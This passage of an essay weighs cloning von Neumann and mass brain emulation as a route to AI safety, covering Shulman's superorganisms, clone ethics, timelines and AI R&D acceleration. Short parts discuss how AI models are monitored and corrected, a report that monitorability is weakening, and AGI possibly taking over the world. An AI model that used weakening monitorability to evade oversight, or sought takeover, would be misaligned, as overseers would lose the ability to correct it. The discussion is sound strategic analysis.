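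A clone who left might work against the project's aims. In the discussion of *Taking Clones Seriously*, one reader asked how likely a clone of an AI safety researcher would be to work on safety rather than on something irrelevant or harmful. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen favours human intelligence amplification, but his *HIA and X-risk part 2* lists ways it could backfire. One is that very intelligent people may be drawn to ambitious, technical, puzzle-like work, including research on making AI more capable.

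The clones might also stay united but pursue their own interests. A commenter imagined them building a superintelligence that served only their own "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's term for what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Someone replied that this isn't necessarily an objection, because a future based on von Neumann's values might be as good as one based on everyone's. Another reader would have trusted the physicist Richard Feynman with it.

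Von Neumann's politics are a reason for more concern. Around 1950 he favoured a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. His clones would not inherit that opinion, but his brilliance did not stop him from holding it. If 100,000 similar people were in charge, few dissenters would be in a position to object.

Another commenter told Dai that MSI-1 sounded totalitarian. Dai did not dispute this. He replied that the commenter would be surprised to learn what he meant by the "institutional controls" of MSI-2, and recommended a paper on the subject.

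### Superorganisms

In that paper, Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, defines a superorganism as a group of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. He describes how an owner could produce one:

1. Save an emulation when it is rested and at its most productive.
2. Test copies of it exhaustively, put them in staged situations, and observe their software directly to learn where their loyalties lie.
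3. Make as many copies of the approved version as there is work to do.
4. Delete each copy after a short time, before its values can drift, and replace it with a fresh one.

The same method would raise output, perhaps severalfold on short tasks, because no copy would be tired. An owner could also try different kinds of education on thousands or millions of copies, keep the best performers as templates and delete the rest.

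This depends on emulations that accept deletion. Shulman thinks some people already hold views that would let them accept it. Someone who cares about psychological continuity, and not about a particular body or copy, might see being replaced by yesterday's version as no worse than waking up with no memory of the night before. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere.

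A government could use such copies to enforce a liberal constitution, prevent weapons development or police a treaty. It could also staff an army, a bureaucracy and a police force with one officer for every resident, and Shulman acknowledges that this could produce a permanent totalitarian state. He also considers a war in which a surprise attack would destroy the enemy, but the attacker would lose 90% of its own population. Ordinary people would have strong reasons not to start such a war, but a superorganism could replace its dead and might see the losses as routine.

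Robin Hanson doubted that shared values would achieve so much. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, he argued that people with identical values can still coordinate badly. Teams and firms enforce loyalty much better than nations do, which suggests that loyalty gets harder to enforce as a group grows. Constantly resetting workers to one saved version would also erase what they had learned in different jobs, and a mind that is best on average may be worse at each job than a specialist. Hanson thought contracts and property rights could provide most of the same benefits, since an emulation could agree to the terms of its life before anyone created it. He expected emulation organisations to be somewhat larger than today's, but not to span a civilisation.

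Hanson's objection is serious for MSI-2, which needs ten billion emulations to act together. Dai's plan also has an earlier weakness, because the project would have to trust the MSI-1 clones before it had any reliable way to test them. The clones would build the emulations and could design controls for them, but none of those controls would work on the clones themselves.

### Are people easier to align than AI?

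Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think enhanced people would be much easier to trust than an AI. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they describe humans as "pre-aligned". A modestly enhanced person would have essentially the same brain architecture and emotions as everyone else, and the smartest people have the same basic social motives as the rest of us. They concede that worrying about a power grab is reasonable, but expect the problem to be manageable if the people start out visibly altruistic, their intelligence increases slowly, and they work in a well-designed institution.

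MSI-1 fits these conditions poorly. Nobody can observe whether a newborn is altruistic, although a government could choose a donor with a good record. Benson-Tilsen thinks restricting enhancement to morally good people would be largely infeasible and ethically fraught. The later stages fit them even less well, because the move from clones to emulations would be a sudden increase in power.

Beren Millidge, an AI and neuroscience researcher, took the opposite view in November 2025. He argued that we already know people can be selfish, plan betrayals and change once they have power. Developers can retrain an AI, return it to an earlier version, inspect its reasoning and test copies of it under different conditions. They can do almost none of this with a person, and each experiment in raising one takes about twenty years. An enhanced population also contains many different minds, each of which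 could go wrong in its own way. Millidge accepts that cloning and similar upbringings would reduce this variation, but expects chance in development to preserve some of it.

Millidge's point about reading an AI's reasoning is weaker than it was in 2025, because the UK AI Security Institute report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) finds that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening. His other comparisons still hold, but they apply much less to MSI-2, since the controls he values in AI are close to those Shulman described for emulations.

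In *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future*, a reply to Millidge, LessWrong user kh argues that control matters less if the new minds start out similar to ours. If small changes to how a mind is built tend to cause only small changes in its values, and people's present values are reasonably good, a slightly modified person should still have reasonably good values. Enhanced people would also grow up in many families and countries, so no single organisation would control them. A commenter added that it would be fine if about 1% of enhanced people were psychopaths, because the rest could deal with them.

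The argument from similarity supports Dai's plan, but the argument from dispersal counts against it, because the plan would put all the enhanced people in one national project and try to give them one goal. The same commenter would be happy to hand the future to about ten enhanced clones of themselves, but would edit different genes in each so that they did not all share the same flaw. Because Dai's clones would be alike, they would coordinate better but be worse at keeping one another in check.

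### The ethics of raising clones

Readers of *Taking Clones Seriously* disagreed about whether a government would wrong anyone by making the clones. The post suggests that it might be wrong to copy von Neumann without his consent, which nobody can now obtain. Some readers replied that he is dead and cannot suffer, that his heirs could give permission, and that identical twins don't need each other's consent to exist. Cloning a living donor who consents would avoid most of this dispute.

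The children cannot consent either, but this is true of every child. One commenter concluded that cloning a genius is as ethical as having children in the usual way if the parents treat them well. The author saw a considerable difference between a couple who hope their child will do some good and a large organisation that creates a child for a task. The philosopher Joel Feinberg's idea of a child's right to an open future helps explain why. He argued that adults should not close off important choices before a child is old enough to make them. Indoctrination from birth is an attempt to close them off, and although ambitious parents do some of this too, they rarely have the support of a state.

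Expectations could also do harm. A child who knows they are a clone of Einstein may feel like a failure if they don't transform physics. One reader therefore suggested giving the babies to carefully screened adoptive parents without telling the parents about the cloning. Another pointed out that special treatment can prepare a child for an exceptional role, as it does for the Dalai Lama, and that gifted children often suffer when schools fail to recognise them. In an Australian study of 60 exceptionally gifted children, 33 were never allowed to skip a year, and those who had to stay with their age group did much worse than those who skipped two or more. So parents would at least need to know that their child was unusually able.

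Adoption would also avoid raising the children in institutions, which one commenter noted works very badly for babies. But MSI-1 would need up to 100,000 good homes, and children who grew up in separate families and chose their own careers would probably not all work on brain emulation. A government that required a common upbringing would keep more of the coordination Dai wanted, but it would have to decide what to do with a clone who wanted to leave.

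## Is enhancing humans an alternative to AI, or a complement?

Dai's plan would delay AI until there are enhanced people. Several writers discussed whether human enhancement is an alternative to AI or a complement after 2012, but few started from his post on modest superintelligences. Most links to the post are in comments, many of which Dai wrote.

In 2013, Luke Muehlhauser, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote an early assessment of raising human intelligence in general, without mentioning clones. He listed Dai's 2011 strategy post as earlier work and thanked Dai for feedback. He doubted that building Friendly AI requires people far more capable than today's best. He thought researchers with IQs of 130 to 170 could probably do it in 50 to 150 years if they worked on the right problems and were not racing against people building unfriendly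 AI, which is easier. If they failed, he expected the cause to be a lack of rationality and philosophical skill, and he was not confident that either improves much above an IQ of about 140. His biggest worry was that enhancement would spread and speed up science and the economy generally. He leaned, sadly, towards the view that a slower-growing world has a better chance of getting Friendly AI.

One commenter replied that what matters is how often a team is wrong when it believes it has built a Friendly AI, and that a team at IQ 200 should be wrong less often than one at IQ 150. This is a good reply if humanity gets only one attempt, but it does not address Muehlhauser's worry about growth.

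People seem to have come to the idea of mass-producing von Neumann in several ways. Khan traced it in *Cloning the mentat* to news about attempts to clone the woolly mammoth. Alvaro de Menard, a pseudonymous blogger, wrote in "Two Paths to the Future" (March 2021) that the best choice was to clone von Neumann a million times, ten times as many clones as in MSI-1. *Taking Clones Seriously*, from the same year, starts from a remark by Yudkowsky that the safety researcher Paul Christiano was one of the few people even trying to have foundational ideas, and that with ten more of him "something might go right". It asks a funder such as Open Philanthropy to find out what cloning someone would cost and how much good it might do, but does not recommend cloning.

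Some readers thought the money would be better spent on salaries. One suggested paying brilliant AI researchers a million dollars a year to work on safety, and another asked how cloning compares with hiring the top 100 contestants from each International Mathematical Olympiad for twenty years. Dai's price of $10 million per clone would cover ten years of a million-dollar salary, and the researcher could start immediately. Salaries are the better use of the money unless, as Dai suspected, the problem is too hard for anyone now alive.

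In 2022, Dai quoted his 2011 post and asked whether some organisation should put a lot of resources into the strategy, in the hope that AI was still far enough away. He thought it could add at least a few percentage points to the chance of survival "even now". One reader proposed that employers in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, offer IVF with polygenic scores as a staff benefit. Another said they would happily have raised a von Neumann clone. A third argued that lifting children out of poverty would produce the same gain in intelligence more cheaply and more justly. That might well raise average intelligence more, but Dai's strategy needs people of extreme ability.

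### From copying people to engineering them

The most persistent recent advocate is Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a mathematician who spent seven years at MIRI. According to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Singularity crisis ahead?*, he concluded that he was not smart enough to work out how to keep AI from destroying humanity, and he doesn't think anyone else is either.

*Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (Benson-Tilsen, 2024) sets the goal of creating many people who are 7 SD above the mean in cognitive ability, a level about one person in a trillion reaches. Cloning cannot do this, because there is less than a 1% chance that anyone at that level is alive to copy. Even if someone cloned a +6 SD person 100,000 times, only about a dozen of the clones would reach +7 SD if clones correlate with their original at 0.8, and probably none would at 0.5.

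Benson-Tilsen's preferred method is germline engineering, which means making a baby from a cell whose genome contains unusually many variants that raise IQ. If selection or editing moves a polygenic score by *s* SD, and the score correlates with IQ at *R*, the expected gain is

gain = *s* × *R* × 15 IQ points

He takes *R* as about 1/3 and *s* as 10, which gives 50 points, or 3.3 SD. Reaching +7 SD from an average starting point would take *s* = 21, so his target presumably relies on better scores, exceptional parents, or both. The gain also depends on *R*. With the correlation of 0.15 that Lin and colleagues found between fraternal twins, 10 SD of selection would add only about 22 points, but if scores explain 19% of the variance, as Nucleus Genomics reports, it would add about 65. All these figures assume that small genetic effects keep adding up far outside the range anyone has measured.

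Benson-Tilsen describes several ways to get such a genome, including editing stem cells, assembling the best chromosomes from different cells, and iterated meiotic selection. In iterated meiotic selection, a laboratory repeatedly puts cells through meiosis, the division that shuffles chromosomes when the body makes eggs and sperm, and keeps the best cells from each round. He estimates that this method could provide more than 10 standard deviations of selection in a few months for roughly $100,000, once someone learns to induce meiosis in cells that will keep growing in culture.

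The main bottleneck afterwards is giving the cell the right epigenetic state, the pattern of chemical marks that determines which genes are active. Without it, the embryo will not develop properly. Eggs and sperm acquire these marks naturally, but nobody fully understands which marks matter or how to put them on a cultured cell. Cloning has a similar problem. An egg often fails to reset the marks on an adult cell's nucleus, which is a major reason so few cloned monkeys survive.

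Investors are funding some of the underlying technology. *MIT Technology Review* reported in October 2025 that the company Preventive had raised $30 million to study whether embryo editing can be safe. The *Wall Street Journal* reported the next month that its backers include Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. The company says it aims to prevent hereditary disease. A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* guesses that $200 million to $1 billion could make strong enhancement technically possible in five to ten years. Preventive's $30 million is 3% to 15% of that.

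### Is there enough time?

Nobody could produce a clone in 2027, and even one conceived then would not turn 20 until about 2047. Beren Millidge, the researcher who thinks enhanced people would be harder to align than AI, estimated in 2025 that the full technology for engineering people is 15 to 30 years from wide use. The first people engineered this way would then need at least 20 years to grow up and some more years to solve anything, so he expects the whole programme to take at least 40 to 50 years. A huge budget would not shorten this much. Millidge calculates that $1 trillion could pay for 10 million enhanced babies a year at $100,000 each, but they would still need just as long to grow up.

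Benson-Tilsen accepts much of this objection. In *Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?* (2026), he writes that germline engineering is "almost totally useless" if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives within 15 years. By AGI he means a machine that can improve itself and would probably take over the world soon after it is created. But he thinks no one should be confident that AGI will arrive that soon, and he argues that even a small chance of a long wait makes the work worthwhile.

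His argument uses a constant yearly chance *h* that AGI arrives, given that it has not arrived already. If enhanced people would make the world safe once they are ready, then having them ready in 40 years instead of 50 reduces the risk of extinction by

(1 − *h*)^40 − (1 − *h*)^50

The 5% and 10% cases in the table are Dai's, and the other two extend the same calculation. The third column applies to clones conceived almost immediately.

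| Yearly chance of AGI | Median wait | No AGI within 20 years | No AGI within 40 years | Gain from being ready in 40 years instead of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 34 years | 67% | 45% | 8.2 points |
| 5% | 14 years | 36% | 13% | 5.2 points |
| 10% | 7 years | 12% | 1.5% | 1.0 point |
| 20% | 3 years | 1.2% | 0.01% | 0.01 points |

Reducing extinction risk by one percentage point is worth a great deal, so Benson-Tilsen's conclusion holds at 10% a year but fails at 20%. The last column also has to be multiplied by the chance that enhanced people would make the world safe, which may be low. Dai's "few percentage" points are plausible on similar assumptions. At 5% a year, a three-point gain requires about a one-in-twelve chance that the clones succeed, and at 10% it requires about one in four.

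However, the yearly chance of AGI may not be constant. Someone might think AGI is likely within ten years, but that if it hasn't come by then, there must be a serious obstacle. For that person, the yearly chance is high now and low later, so enhancement is worth more than the 10% row suggests.

Evidence from late 2026 suggests the chance is now high. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying research at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (baseline dates from Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, according to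 Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

The size of the acceleration is uncertain. Lorica reports estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and 1.4 times when it included other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. But METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Benson-Tilsen had argued that AI would not much accelerate the most important research, because coding is not the bottleneck there, and METR's findings count against this. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that a naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds, implies superintelligence within a year. Even if it took ten times as long, a clone conceived in 2027 would still be in primary school when superintelligence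 arrived.

### The case for stopping AI first

Yudkowsky and Soares therefore treat a halt to AI development as a precondition. They write in *Why would making humans smarter help?* that the enhancement plan can't run alongside AI development, because even people well beyond Einstein's level probably couldn't solve alignment and build a safe superintelligence quickly enough to win an arms race. They hope that many enhanced researchers would have years or decades to work without such a race. They are also much more confident that AI companies must stop than that enhancement would work, and they invite people who dislike enhancement to support a halt anyway.

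Benson-Tilsen agrees that a pause is a top priority, but he thinks people will eventually get around a ban, so humanity must use the time to find a more lasting solution. If enhancement is the only such solution, having it a year sooner is worth as much as extending the pause by a year. On this view, enhancement complements a ban on AI, and perhaps eventually AI itself, since the enhanced researchers might build an aligned AI.

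On Millidge's schedule, though, the ban would have to hold for 40 years before the first enhanced adults made much difference, and they would then need time to work. Benson-Tilsen hopes that a credible plan for raising human intelligence would make people less eager to take risks with AI, but he doesn't expect the effect to be large. One commenter doubted there would be any effect, arguing that developers are building AGI because they expect it to be cheaper, more controllable and available sooner, not to make up for a shortage of clever people.

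### Could each speed up the other?

AI could shorten the biological research. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that AI restricted to biotechnology might help, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted in his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace" that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. But AI can't shorten childhood, so even if it reduced Millidge's 15 to 30 years of development to three, the first enhanced adults would still be more than two decades away.

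Enhancing adults would avoid that wait. Benson-Tilsen thinks editing genes in adult brains could add at most 2 or 3 SD, because many of the relevant genes have already had their effect. Other approaches, such as implants that connect brain areas, would need a long series of experiments that each take months or years. He would probably join an adult programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project, but without one he expects adult methods to take decades too. Millidge thinks neuroscience good enough to monitor and correct enhanced people might also be good enough to emulate a brain or copy its algorithms into a machine. He concludes that enhancement matures before AI in surprisingly few scenarios.

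Smarter people might also bring dangerous AI closer. Benson-Tilsen had always assumed that more brainpower is good, and wrote *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) after several people asked him whether it is. *HIA and X-risk part 2* (January 2026) collects arguments against his own programme, not all of which he endorses. It distinguishes "Red" AI research, which scales up methods that already work and needs large data centres, from "Blue" research, which looks for new ideas and may need only ordinary computers. Blue research depends more on difficult ideas, so enhancement would probably accelerate it more. Blue research is also harder to regulate, so a ban that closed the big laboratories could leave enhanced people free to do the kind of research they would speed up most.

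Human enhancement may help alignment less than it helps capabilities research. Capabilities researchers can try many things in parallel and see what works, and one success often leads to others. Alignment researchers often have to understand many reasons why earlier proposals fail before they can contribute, and the hardest problems may only appear in machines that nobody has built. Persuading the public and negotiating laws would not go much faster either, because most people involved would not be enhanced. These arguments are fairly convincing for modest enhancement that spreads widely. They are weaker for a small number of people at +7 SD, since Benson-Tilsen thinks alignment needs exceptional individuals more than capabilities research does.

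### Copies of an AI instead of copies of a person

AI may supply the many fast copies of a very able mind that MSI-2 was supposed to provide. In the same 2024 essay, Amodei describes a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and runs as millions of copies, each thinking at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. A million copies at ten times human speed would do 10^7 genius-years of thinking a year, a hundred times as much as MSI-1 and one ten-thousandth as much as MSI-2.

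Cotra estimates that Anthropic's researchers may already be getting a similar speed-up. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, so they must be improving more than twice as fast as before, perhaps up to three times. In a simple model where labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, making algorithmic progress *g* times as fast takes *g*² times as much labour, or 4 to 9 times. New ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra raises her guess to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelve times.

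Cotra compares this to researchers living ten days for each day that passes outside, the speed Dai gave his emulations. She doubts Anthropic could have achieved the same by hiring any number of people. This fits the earlier calculation for sequential work, in which speed mattered more than numbers. But her figure is very uncertain and applies only to AI research.

AI copies have a great advantage over clones because each starts with everything the original has learned. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, made this distinction in 2021 in a thought experiment about a machine that duplicates adults instantly. In it, the copies produce innovations that raise productivity, and the gains pay for more copies. With clones, each cycle would take a generation.

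The analogy with MSI-2 also fails because an accurate emulation of von Neumann would begin with his values, whereas a model's values depend on how its developers train it. But Benson-Tilsen thinks brain emulation carries a much higher risk of distorting values than the other methods he discusses, because engineers would fill in many details with whatever happened to work. He also warns that a partly successful emulation project could be a major advance towards AGI.

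Ownership also differs, because several competing companies now sell access to their models. The copies are therefore part of the kind of race that Dai wanted to prevent through one country's large lead.

### Dai's later view

Dai still prefers the plan he outlined in 2011. In *Trying to understand my own cognitive edge* (2025), he recalls being almost alone for many years in thinking that "plan A" should be to stop AI development and increase human intelligence. When someone later asked what he would do if AI development weren't paused, he replied that humans are terrible at strategy as well as philosophy, so good strategic advice from AI would help a lot if people could trust it.

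The 2025 post also gives a reason to doubt that enhancement would be enough. Dai estimates from his SAT score that his IQ is about 135, though he suspects this is too low, and he remembers many people in cryptography being much smarter than he was. He nevertheless reached several important ideas years before others took them seriously. He tentatively attributes this to having no employer whose interests could bias him and to being less overconfident than most people, because cryptographers quickly expose one another's mistakes. If he is right, overconfidence and institutional pressure can delay important ideas by years or decades, even among people with much higher IQs. Genetic enhancement might then fail unless people also find ways to reduce both.

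This is one man's account of his own success, and luck could explain some of it. A commenter replied that a large increase in the number of very intelligent people would also produce more who are both intelligent and wise. Benson-Tilsen relies on the same argument, which is one reason he wants enhancement available to as many families as possible. The argument supports MSI-1 much less, because clones would vary less in traits like wisdom. Their indoctrination would also subject them to the kind of institutional pressure that Dai says he succeeded by avoiding.
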